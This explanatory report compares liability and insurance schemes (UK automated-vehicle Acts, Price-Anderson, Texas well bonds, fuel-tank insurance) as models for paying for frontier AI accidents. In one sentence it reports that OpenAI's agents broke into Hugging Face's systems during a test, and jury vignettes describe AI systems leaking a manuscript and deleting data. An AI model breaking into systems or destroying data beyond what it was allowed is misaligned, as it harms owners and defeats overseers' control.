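Suppose a car's software fails to recognise a cyclist, and the car hits the cyclist and causes £3 million in losses. The insurer pays the cyclist the full amount, or £2.4 million if the cyclist was 20% to blame. Once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed that amount, the insurer can claim reimbursement from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist. If the manufacturer was liable for the full loss, it owes the insurer what the insurer paid. If the insurer cannot prove that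 the manufacturer or anyone else was liable, it bears the cost itself.

The Act also prevents the insurer from profiting. If the cyclist had settled for £2.5 million and the insurer then recovered £3 million from the manufacturer, the insurer would have to pay the cyclist the extra £500,000, ignoring interest.

The insurer may find it hard to recover the money. It can claim against a negligent driver or, under product liability law, against the vehicle's producer, but the law firm Hogan Lovells expects it to be hard to separate the effects of the system's behaviour, human intervention and road conditions. In Britain, a producer also has a defence if nobody in its position could have been expected to discover the defect with the knowledge of the time. That defence might help the maker of a driving system that learned its behaviour from data. According to *Clearing the road ahead*, a guide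 by the law firm DWF, insurers will at least need time-stamped records of whether the vehicle was driving itself.

The 2018 Act gives the insurer a stronger claim against the manufacturer than ordinary subrogation, which is subject to any liability cap in the policyholder's contract. The manufacturer owes the insurer what it owed the injured person, who never agreed to a cap. If a taxi operator agreed to cap the liability of the maker of its driving software, the cap would probably not protect the maker from the operator's insurer.

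A reimbursement clause might still undo this result. If the taxi operator had promised to repay the software company for all claims, the software company could pay the insurer and then demand the money from the operator. The operator's motor policy might not cover such a promise, so the operator could bear the whole cost of an accident its own insurer had already paid for.

The Act does not cover damage to the vehicle itself, goods it carries for hire, or property in the insured person's care. It caps property damage claims at the amount that motorists must insure by law, but sets no cap for deaths and injuries. A person in charge of the car gets nothing from the insurer if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was not appropriate.

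### Altered and outdated software

The policy may deny or reduce an insured person's own claim if they directly caused the accident by changing the car's software in a way the policy prohibits, or by failing to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay the cyclist, but can then recover the money from the person responsible, as far as the policy allows. This resembles the American trucking rule, and the insurer likewise bears the risk that the person cannot repay it.

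The Act gives more protection to people who did not buy the policy. If an employee alters the software of a company car, the insurer can use the alteration against the employee only if the employee knew at the time of the accident that the policy prohibited it.

Frontier models would complicate this distinction. A car owner either installs a safety update or does not, but an AI developer often changes a hosted model without any action by the deployer. The system that caused an accident may then differ from the one the deployer's insurer assessed, even though the deployer made no changes and missed no updates. A deployer that runs its own copy of a model is more like the car owner, since it can retrain the model or keep an old version.

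### The 2024 Act, and whether anyone has used the scheme

Under the 2018 Act, the insurer's liability applies only to vehicles on an official list. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* abolishes the list and applies the liability to vehicles the government has authorised. It also changes the test of whether a vehicle is driving itself. The original test is whether a person is controlling the vehicle or needs to monitor it, while the new one is whether an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The vehicle's records should show whether the feature was engaged.

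The insurer's liability under the 2024 Act also depends on whether an insured person was using the vehicle. A thief would not normally be insured, so someone injured by a stolen car might need another source of compensation. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which British motor insurers fund, will be the insurer of last resort for accidents caused by uninsured drivers, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*.

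Each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for the way it drives. If the company breaks a regulatory requirement and road users suffer loss, the government can issue it a redress notice, which can apply even to "inconvenience" or "annoyance", as CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains. The government can therefore act against the company without waiting for an insurer to sue it.

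The scheme has apparently not yet paid a claim. The official list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), was still empty in May 2026, five years after the insurer's liability came into force. Uber and the AI company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in September, but Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that a licensed driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the journey. A permit for driverless trials had been available since 15 May, but no operator in London had completed its first stage. By October, no company had launched a fully autonomous passenger service anywhere in Europe, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

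Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) concludes that robotaxis with a safety driver probably fall outside the 2018 Act, because a person has to monitor the vehicle. If the software makes the car swerve and the driver has time to correct it but does not, the victim can claim for the driver's negligence. If nobody could have reacted in time, the victim may have to sue the software company, which is the kind of case Parliament had wanted to spare victims.

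The full system under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is due in late 2027, according to Anthony Gold Solicitors. Parliament still has to approve the safety standard. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* describes it as that of a careful and competent human driver.

### American nuclear reactors

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when electric utilities and reactor suppliers were unwilling to risk unlimited liability for a nuclear accident. The owner of each plant must buy as much liability insurance as insurers will sell, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors in the country split the rest equally per reactor, up to a maximum. They pay only after an accident, so the industry doesn't keep $15 billion in a fund.

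The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the following amounts, which rest on 95 reactors taking part.

| Source of money | Maximum payment | Total available |
|---|---|---|
| Liability policy for the site of the accident | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| Charges on all large reactors | $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on those charges | $7.9 million each | $0.8 billion |
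| All sources | | $16.3 billion |

Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The site's insurers pay $500 million, and reactor operators pay about $47.4 million for each of the 95 reactors. Operators don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the money would take two years. Collecting the whole pool would take more than six.

An owner with one reactor would therefore pay less than 1% of the $5 billion, even if its own mistake had caused the accident. It still has reason to be careful, because it would probably lose the reactor and the income from it. But the owners of the other 94 reactors would pay most of the damages, so they have an unusually strong interest in how well their competitors run their plants.

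Victims cannot collect more than the $16.3 billion from the nuclear industry. If damages exceeded that amount, Congress would decide whether to provide more money and where to find it. Ordinary property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents. Insurers' new AI exclusions are similar, but nobody has created a compulsory scheme to replace the missing cover, as Congress did for nuclear accidents.

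The only serious test of US nuclear liability insurance was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million of cover and began paying before anyone had decided who was at fault. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, some of whom later returned what they had not spent. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

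The scheme provided emergency help quickly after Three Mile Island, but lawsuits over the accident continued until 2003, 24 years later. No American accident has yet required the shared charges, so nobody knows how smoothly the operators of 95 reactors would pay them.

### Two ways to channel a claim

Channelling can direct either the cost of an accident or the legal liability for it to one party. The United States channels the cost of nuclear accidents. Victims can still sue a company that supplied a faulty valve, but the plant's insurance and the industry's shared charges cover whatever the supplier owes. Most other countries with nuclear power channel legal liability, so victims can bring claims only against the plant's operator.

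Suppose a faulty valve causes a $2 billion accident at a nuclear plant. In the United States, a victim could sue the valve maker and use the case to find out what its engineers knew. The plant's insurance would pay the first $500 million of the damages, and the country's reactor operators would pay the rest, about $15.8 million per reactor. The valve maker would pay none of the damages. In a country that channels legal liability to the operator, the valve maker would also pay nothing to victims, but it would not have to defend itself in court or let their lawyers read its records.

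Either method lets suppliers avoid buying insurance against the same accident. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, argues that many suppliers would probably have stayed out of the industry without some limit on liability. Both methods weaken a supplier's incentive to make a safer valve, unless the operator can make the supplier pay. The main international nuclear conventions allow the operator to recover from a supplier if their contract expressly provides for it. A reimbursement clause can therefore decide who bears the final cost, even where a statute channels every claim to one company.

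For AI, channelling cost would let a victim sue the developer, the deployer and any vendor between them, and one insurance arrangement would pay for all three. Channelling legal liability would be simpler because the companies would have no reason to argue in court about their shares of fault. But if the law made only the deployer liable, victims could lose their best chance of finding out what the developer knew about its model.

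### Did nuclear insurers make reactors safer?

An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe at a plant has good reason to inspect the plant beforehand. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance can reduce accidents when the risk is catastrophic and a specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, covers only a few companies. Such an insurer can check safety practices, refuse cover and pay for research that no single policyholder would fund. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, though AIUC did not fund his research.

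The nuclear industry is a good example. One group, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all the private liability cover for American plants. A single company owned by the plant owners, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers the cost of stabilising and decontaminating a site. After Three Mile Island, the owners set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited considers that body's ratings when setting premiums.

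It is hard to tell how much this improved safety. The government licenses and inspects every reactor and tightened its rules after 1979, so a fall in accidents could be due to regulators, insurers, better equipment or experience. The liability premium alone can't have done much. It averages about $1.5 million a year per site, so even a 20% discount for good safety would save a plant only $300,000 a year. The insurers' power to refuse cover probably matters more, because a plant needs the cover to operate.

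Congress used another method for companies that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy. The government reimburses these contractors for what they owe the public after an accident, up to $16.6 billion per accident, which removes their financial reason to prevent one. The department can therefore penalise them for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for deliberate violations. These penalties apply even without an accident, so they can change the behaviour of a contractor that could never pay for a catastrophe.

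### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson argue that a company that doesn't pay for its worst possible accidents receives a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public. If a similar accident struck three American reactors, Price-Anderson would cap liability at $47.8 billion, because the charges would apply separately for each reactor. With the same damages, Congress or the victims would have to cover more than $42 billion.

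The annual value of such a subsidy depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected cost above the $16.3 billion cap is then about $837,000 a year, more than half the average site's liability premium. If the chance is one in a million, the expected cost is about $84,000. Such accidents are too rare for either side to settle from experience how likely they are.

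Supporters reply that victims get more reliable compensation in return. The American Nuclear Society points out that victims who can sue may still not be paid, because a utility can run out of money after paying the first claims. Under Price-Anderson, the money comes from insurers and the whole industry, and the plant's owner must give up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

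This is a better argument for compulsory insurance than for the cap. Congress could require the same $16.3 billion of cover and still let victims claim any further losses from the plant owner's own assets. Japan does not cap its operators' liability, but its government still had to provide financial support after Fukushima. Removing the cap would make the owner risk more of its own money but would not ensure that it could pay for all the damage.

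### What these schemes depend on

Each of these schemes starts with a party who is easy to identify. A truck has an owner and a policy, a car has an insured user, and a reactor has a licensed operator. An AI accident may involve a hospital, a software vendor and a developer, so a statute would have to choose which of them pays first. A legislature can make this choice before anyone knows who is to blame, as Britain did by making the car's insurer pay first even when the manufacturer caused the accident.

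Identifying the company that must pay first may be harder than deciding which kind of company it should be. A developer that runs a model on its own computers knows who its customers are, but a business that downloads a model can use it without telling anyone. A rule that made the deployer's insurer pay first would also not have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test, because there was no deployer.

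As the London taxis suggest, a British-style rule for AI that applied only to systems nobody needs to monitor would not cover the clinic whose doctor must approve each set of medication instructions. Many businesses keep a person in charge while an AI system is new, so the rule might miss most accidents in the years when victims find it hardest to prove fault. The 2024 Act's test, which depends on whether a particular feature is engaged, would be easier to adapt, but a regulator would first have to decide which features of a general-purpose model to authorise.

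Insurers and legislators also need a way to measure the activity. A trucking insurer can count vehicles, and legislators could set the same charge for each reactor under Price-Anderson. Even counting reactors has caused some trouble. Congress decided that several small reactors at one plant could count as one, so the operator of a plant with six 120-megawatt units would pay at most $165.9 million in charges after an accident instead of about $995 million.

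For AI, a charge based on fees or computing power would be easy to calculate but might have little to do with risk. An advertising agency and a clinic could each spend $100,000 a year on the same model, with the agency using it to write slogans and the clinic using it to calculate doses. If both paid the same charge, the agency would subsidise the clinic. A charge based on risk would have to depend on what each deployer lets the model do, which can change within hours.

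A truck or car can injure only so many people in one crash, so an insurer can usually estimate its worst loss. A nuclear accident could cost more than insurers can afford, which is why Congress capped liability. If one faulty AI model caused an accident at each of 1,000 deployers in the same week, even a $750,000 guarantee per accident would cost insurers $750 million, and a single AI accident could cost far more than any guarantee. A cap could make the insurers' share affordable, but only by leaving the rest to victims or taxpayers.

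An insurer's guarantee also helps victims only if the business is insured. Trucking companies and their insurers file proof of cover with the federal regulator, which can telephone the insurer to check that a policy is still in force. An insurer that wants to cancel the MCS-90 guarantee must give the trucking company 35 days' notice and, if the company has to register, give the regulator 30 days' notice. A reactor cannot operate without a licence, which requires insurance. There is no comparable register of businesses that use frontier models, so a deployer could let its policy lapse without anyone noticing until after an accident. The victim would then need something like the Motor Insurers' Bureau to pay instead.

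## What statistical studies and experiments have found

Requiring companies to insure or guarantee their potential liabilities helps victims collect compensation. Economic theory does not settle whether it also makes accidents rarer, because insurance can make a judgment-proof company more careful or, through moral hazard, less careful. Economists have tested this on Texas oil wells and on underground fuel tanks in the Midwest. For AI, the closest evidence is a 2026 experiment on how jurors divide blame and a 2026 attempt to price an agent's risk from records of its behaviour.

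### Texas oil producers

A small oil producer that goes bankrupt can leave the state to deal with its unplugged wells. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, a guarantee that pays for clean-up if the company does not. Insurers price each bond based on the producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

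*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used the state's administrative records to measure the effect of the bond requirement. Each company had to post its bond when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator assigns the renewal months, so companies could not choose to renew last, and for a year producers with bonds operated alongside similar producers without them. These figures are from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

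| Outcome | Before the bond rule | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of producers leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Wells abandoned each month by departing companies | about 16 | about 3 |

The smallest fifth of producers each earned less than about $27,000 a year, so they had very little to lose. More than a quarter of them left in the year the rule took effect. Despite these departures, the number of abandoned wells fell by about four-fifths. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly 23%, though that estimate is imprecise. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%.

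Most of these are before-and-after comparisons within one state, so something else might have improved Texas wells at the same time. Boomhower reviewed the other rules that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. When he repeated the analysis with Louisiana as a comparison, the results for departures and abandoned wells held up, but the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%. The blowout figures need the most caution because he could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, and he dated the change from June 2001, nine months before anyone had to post a bond.

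The American Economic Association notes that many small drillers cut production and that those with the worst records left the market, so work passed to larger companies that followed the rules. The 23% figure therefore doesn't mean that the average small driller became that much more careful. Whether bad drillers reformed or left hardly matters for groundwater, but the difference might matter in an AI market, because a bond that worked mainly by removing small deployers would leave customers with fewer companies to choose from. For oil, Boomhower suggests that some of the lost production may have cost society more than it was worth.

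Companies can also shed a liability by selling the asset that carries it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas wells change hands often, and that low-earning wells are especially likely to go to low-earning companies. The new owners pump about as much as before but are less likely to plug the well. A deployer could similarly move its riskiest agents into a subsidiary with no money, so a bond requirement would have to apply to whoever runs the agents.

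Abandoned wells remained a problem in Texas after the rule. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the bill for plugging and cleaning them up had reached a record $202 million by May 2026. There were more wells, they were deeper, and the work cost more. The bill might have been larger without the bonds, but the bonds did not cover everything that producers left behind.

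### Fuel tanks under private and public insurance

In the late 1980s, new federal rules required the owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to provide it. Owners typically paid about $100 per tank a year, whether the tank was new fibreglass or rusting steel, and fuel taxes supplied most of the money. The Michigan and Illinois funds ran out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

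Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, followed about 236,000 tanks in the three states over 14 years. After the switch, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to the other two states. They estimated that this meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, avoiding around $400 million in cleanup costs.

Private insurers charged less for safer tanks, which explains how this could happen. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner already replacing a tank could pay about $3,000 extra for a double-walled one and save more than $5,300 in premiums over its life, in present value at the time of purchase. Another insurer refused to cover a typical 1975 system. The public funds gave owners no such reason to replace a tank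 before it leaked.

The comparison also avoids a common problem in insurance research, which is that risky companies may choose to buy more cover. Where the public fund existed, it was so cheap that practically every owner used it.

The most serious doubt is that Michigan's tank owners may have reported fewer leaks without having fewer. Private insurers raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak, which gave owners some reason not to report it. Yin and colleagues admit that there is little hard data on hidden leaks, but they think hiding one would have been foolish. The federal penalty was $11,000 a day, inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank, and an insurer could cancel the cover of anyone who had concealed a leak. Michigan's tanks were also slightly older than its neighbours', and a federal deadline for protecting old tanks from corrosion fell in December 1998, so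 the comparison has to separate the effect of insurance from the effect of age.

Both groups of owners had cover, so the study measures the effect of pricing risk, not of being insured. A reimbursement clause would work much like the Illinois fund if a developer offered it to every deployer and charged them all the same for the model, because careless deployers would pay no more than careful ones. The Michigan result suggests that the developer should charge more for dangerous uses, or reimburse only deployers who take precautions it can check.

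### Cyber insurance has a weaker record

Cyber insurers also charge different customers different prices, but Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) argue that these insurers have often failed to improve their customers' security. One reason is that insurers have little reliable data on which security measures prevent attacks. They also tend to rely on what applicants tell them and seldom check it during the policy year. An insurer that demanded much more could lose customers to a competitor with a shorter questionnaire.

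Fuel tanks are easier to insure in all these respects. An insurer can find out a tank's age and whether it has one wall or two. Unlike corrosion, hackers adapt to better defenses, so a security measure that worked last year may be less effective this year. AI models also change quickly.

The evidence on cyber insurance is less exact than the evidence from Texas or Michigan. It mainly concerns how insurers behave, and there is no comparison group of otherwise identical uninsured companies, so breaches might have been even more common without insurance. Still, the evidence is a reason not to assume that other insurers will watch their customers as closely as nuclear insurers do.

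### How mock jurors divided the blame

Unless a contract divides an accident's cost between two solvent wrongdoers, the split often depends on percentages that a jury chooses. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on how people choose these percentages when generative AI is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online, and each judged two of four invented accidents.

The first was a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. In the second, someone gave a friend with kidney trouble a weight-loss plan written by AI. In the third, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. In the last, an AI system deleted business data after the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. The researchers wrote the facts to suggest roughly these shares of fault.

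| Accident | Victim | AI company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Weight-loss plan | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Leaked manuscript | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Data loss | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The average answers were close to this for the kidnapping and the manuscript. On average, participants assigned more of the blame to the victim of the weight-loss plan (64%) and less to the victim of the data loss (41%).

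At first, participants could also blame the AI system itself, and 36% did so at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault in law, and asked them to divide the blame again. In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the user or the victim. Some of this increase would occur even if participants simply removed the AI's share and scaled up the others in proportion. After allowing for this, blame still shifted from the company that supplied the AI to the user or the victim in 27% of answers.

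Two participants began by giving 10% of the fault to the author whose manuscript was leaked, 40% to the AI company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. The other ended with 25% for the author, 30% for the company and 45% for the editor. If the author had lost $1 million and a court simply deducted the author's own share, the author would recover $900,000 under the first participant's final allocation and $750,000 under the second's.

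| | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Author recovers | $900,000 | $750,000 |
| AI company's share | $550,000 | $300,000 |
| Editor's share | $350,000 | $450,000 |

If the author collected all the damages from the AI company, these percentages would determine whether the editor owed the company $350,000 or $450,000. If the editor had promised to reimburse the company in full, the split between them would no longer matter. The jury would still affect the amount, because the editor would owe either $900,000 or $750,000, depending on how much blame the jury assigned to the author. In a state that bars recovery by victims who are at least half at fault, the author would recover nothing if the jury agreed with the average answer on the weight-loss plan, and the editor would have nothing to reimburse except perhaps legal costs.

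In the last stage, Nguyen and colleagues told participants how the law would turn their percentages into money, and an on-screen calculator showed the sums. Some participants learned of a rule with a sharp threshold. Under pure joint and several liability, for example, a company with 1% of the fault may have to pay everything the victim can recover, so a sympathetic juror could help the victim by finding the company very slightly at fault.

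Only two of the 58 answers that had put no fault on the company changed after participants learned of this rule. Across all four threshold rules, 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned of one. After statistical adjustment, telling people about a threshold made an outcome on the victim's side of it about four percentage points more likely. The few participants who crossed a threshold rarely mentioned the money. One raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which the company became liable for everything, and explained the change by citing a promise about data safety that was not in the story.

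The experiment is too small to rule out a larger effect for some rules. For the 51% rule, the estimate was about seven points, but anything from slightly below zero to 15 was plausible. Participants also decided alone, without lawyers or other jurors to persuade them. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study of real verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to put more than half the blame on a victim in states where doing so would bar recovery. That study could not show cause and effect, but it is a reason not to assume that real jurors ignore the consequences.

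The evidence has a bigger gap on how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a deployer. The experiment treated the AI company as a single defendant, and the researchers left any division between the firm that trained the model and the firm that offered it to the contract between them. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether jurors would assign the developer 70% of the fault, as in the $400 million example, or 20%.

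### Pricing an agent from records of what it did

A developer or insurer that wanted to set prices according to risk, as Michigan's tank insurers did, would need data on AI agents comparable to a tank's age and wall thickness. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose using the agent's log, a record of every file it changed, message it sent and command it ran. Their method scores each action, mainly by whether anyone can undo it and how much it could affect. It then combines the scores with the value of the customer's exposed assets and the policy's terms to estimate the expected claim.

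Suppose an insurer estimates from the log that there is a 2% chance of a failure costing $60,000, the deductible is $10,000 and the limit is higher than the loss. The insurer would pay $50,000 after a failure, so the expected claim is $1,000. If the insurer could trace only 80% of the loss to the agent, the expected claim would fall to $800.

In a simulated market of 25,000 tasks, a single price for everyone differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for prices based on the logs and the customer. Under the single price, customers with little at risk overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and eventually left, much like the harmless buyers in Hay and Spier's example.

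These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. No insurer has a large file of claims for agents' mistakes, so Xu and colleagues calculated the losses with rules they had calibrated on public incidents. The calculated losses depend on the same logs and customer details as the prices, so their agreement is unsurprising. In a review of 300 cases, 295 of the labels passed, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not confirm the dollar amounts. They offer the results as a way of comparing policies, not as rates an insurer could charge.

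The study also used 1,000 real records of agents doing programming tasks, though the customers and losses were still invented. Sending the riskiest 19% of tasks for review or other controls cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. That figure depends partly on assumptions about how much of a loss each control prevents. The firmest result, though more modest, comes from a separate test on 5,000 real records, in which the scores ranked a bad run above a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

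In the simulation, accurate prices alone did not reduce the worst losses, and only reviewing or stopping the agent helped. In Michigan, prices reduced losses because tank owners responded by replacing their tanks. The simulated customers could leave, but they could not lower their premiums by removing an agent's permissions. Real deployers could, so the simulation may understate what good pricing would achieve.

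### What carries over to AI

The Texas and Michigan results apply best to deployers. Like oil producers and filling stations, deployers are numerous and often small, and a single accident could cost some of them more than they own. If a law required deployers to guarantee or insure what they might owe, the evidence suggests that the weakest would leave the market and that accidents would become less common, provided the price of cover reflected the risk. A developer might achieve something similar without a law by requiring such a guarantee in its contracts, although deployers could switch to a developer that did not.

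These findings apply less to the largest accidents. American tank owners reported thousands of leaks a year, typically costing around $100,000 each, so insurers soon learned which tanks were dangerous. Nobody can learn to price the risk of a $50 billion AI accident that way. A bond that a small deployer could afford would also cover almost none of the damage, so the deployer would still be judgment-proof.

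No published study appears to have measured whether reimbursement clauses make AI accidents more or less likely. Researchers could run one if a developer changed its standard clause and applied the new version only as each contract came up for renewal. Deployers under the old and new terms would then operate side by side for a year, as Texas producers did. Researchers would need to see the contracts, most of which are confidential. They would also need a reliable count of accidents, but deployers face no penalty comparable to the $11,000 a day that made tank owners report their leaks.

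## Proposals for dividing the cost of frontier AI accidents

Most proposals for frontier AI deal with accidents too large for a deployer and its insurer to pay for. They differ mainly in whether the developer, its competitors, investors or the government would pay the rest.

### Developers alone, with compulsory insurance

Trout proposes that only developers be liable to the victims of certain catastrophic accidents. Victims would not have to prove fault, but the law would cap a developer's liability. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund his research.

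His 2025 paper argues for compulsory insurance, but only for the few frontier developers and only against catastrophes. Each developer would need a policy of at least about $2 billion. The policy could not exclude dangers that insurers normally refuse to cover, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or the use of biological weapons. Developers also could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a captive insurer.

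Trout contrasts this with a broad rule under which many developers and deployers would each buy about $100 million of cover. Insurers would exclude catastrophes from those policies if the law let them, and the largest companies would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. The rule would therefore mostly affect small accidents, which he thinks existing insurance largely covers.

Insurers do not currently sell the cover that the narrow rule would require. After talking to some of them, Trout expects that a few would offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. Even if the premium stayed at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year.

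Trout favors a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. Suppose five developers own one in equal shares, and one of them causes a $2 billion accident. The other four would bear $1.6 billion, so they would have good reason to inspect that developer's safety measures beforehand. If the developers failed to form a mutual, the government could force insurers to offer the cover jointly. Trout (2026) adds in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that American law already shields insurers from many antitrust claims, although a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer.

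*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that exclusive liability usually determines only whom the victim may sue. The developer can generally still claim contribution or reimbursement from other companies. Deployers might become careless if their victims could not sue them, but a deployer that had promised to reimburse the developer would still have its own money at stake, unless the statute also banned such promises.

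Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price. Trout replies that nuclear insurers managed with very little data. By the 1970s they expected about one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right, while a government report had estimated one every 20,000 years. AI systems are also fairly cheap to test, but they change much faster than reactors, so an estimate may soon be out of date. Trout argues that even crude prices based on a company's size and activity would discourage reckless expansion. But they would not reward a developer for making a particular model safer.

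### Which developers could pay $20 billion?

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. The largest single policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several. In 2025 he thought that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay $20 billion themselves, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt.

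He grouped Anthropic with the start-ups, though he thought it the most likely of them to raise more money after a disaster. The company then had annual revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion. By mid-2026, its share prospectus showed $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than six times a $20 billion bill, though it also had large cloud-computing commitments to meet.

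Trout's test is harder to apply to OpenAI. Trout reported that the company expected $13 billion of revenue in 2025 but was making very large losses. It had raised roughly $60 billion by October 2025, three times the amount in the test, but it cannot pay victims with whatever part of that money it has already spent.

Anthropic's new wealth weakens the argument that leading developers need insurance because they could not pay for an accident. Trout relied more on arguments that also apply to rich companies: developers are racing for customers, each pays for safety research that also benefits its competitors, and their founders tend to be overconfident. A $2 billion policy would add little to what Anthropic can already pay, so it would mainly help if the insurer inspected Anthropic's work. For a developer with $100 million in annual revenue, the same policy might provide most of the money that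 victims could collect.

### Making competitors pay the rest

Another approach, shared residual liability, takes its name from Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). As Trout and colleagues describe it, the rest of the industry pays the remaining damages when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer primarily liable.

Under residual liability, the developer at fault would lose everything it had before its competitors paid anything, so sharing the cost would not make it less careful. For example, if a developer with $10 billion caused a $50 billion accident and its four competitors split the remainder equally, each would owe $10 billion. The American nuclear scheme is more lenient towards the company at fault, which pays the same charge per reactor as every other company.

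Competitors could object that they would be paying for an accident at a company they did not control, and that they might know little about what it was doing. Trout and colleagues answer that developers already share the consequences, because one AI disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. They add that formal liability would encourage developers to police each other.

Developers that agreed to share the cost of accidents would need some power over each other. A mutual insurer could inspect its members and set safety conditions for cover, whereas a developer acting alone can hardly demand to see a rival's test results. The developers might also be unable to pay when victims needed the money, because a disaster that destroyed confidence in AI would hurt all of them at once. A developer that could pay $10 billion today might not be able to pay it then.

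### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, through which investors could cover the costs of frontier AI accidents. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

The developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a return each year. Investors get their money back when the bond matures unless a specified catastrophe happens first, in which case some or all of it goes towards the damage. Because the entity holds the money from the start, victims could be paid even if the developer were insolvent.

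The specified event is called the trigger, and AI Frontiers considers three kinds.

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Matches the legal liability | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable technical event occurs | Releases the money quickly | The event may not be a real catastrophe |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Avoids arguments about which company was to blame | Weakens each developer's own incentive |

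A bond could combine two of these. A technical event might move the money into escrow, and a court's finding of liability would then release it.

AI Frontiers guesses that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. The developer would pay 10% to 14% a year, more than the 6% to 10% that Trout expected insurers to charge for smaller policies. A $400 million bond would cost $40 million to $56 million a year, while the average annual payout would be $8 million. To encourage care, developers rated as riskier by an independent index of safety practices would pay more.

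The first bonds would be small. According to AI Frontiers, they would raise $350 million to $500 million if five developers each paid $10 million a year. That would be about enough to cover the earlier $400 million accident, or about 1% of a $50 billion one. The market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers.

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down AI shares, so investors would lose money on an AI catastrophe bond just as their other investments fell. AI Frontiers suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Such bets cost money, so investors would presumably want a higher return on the bond.

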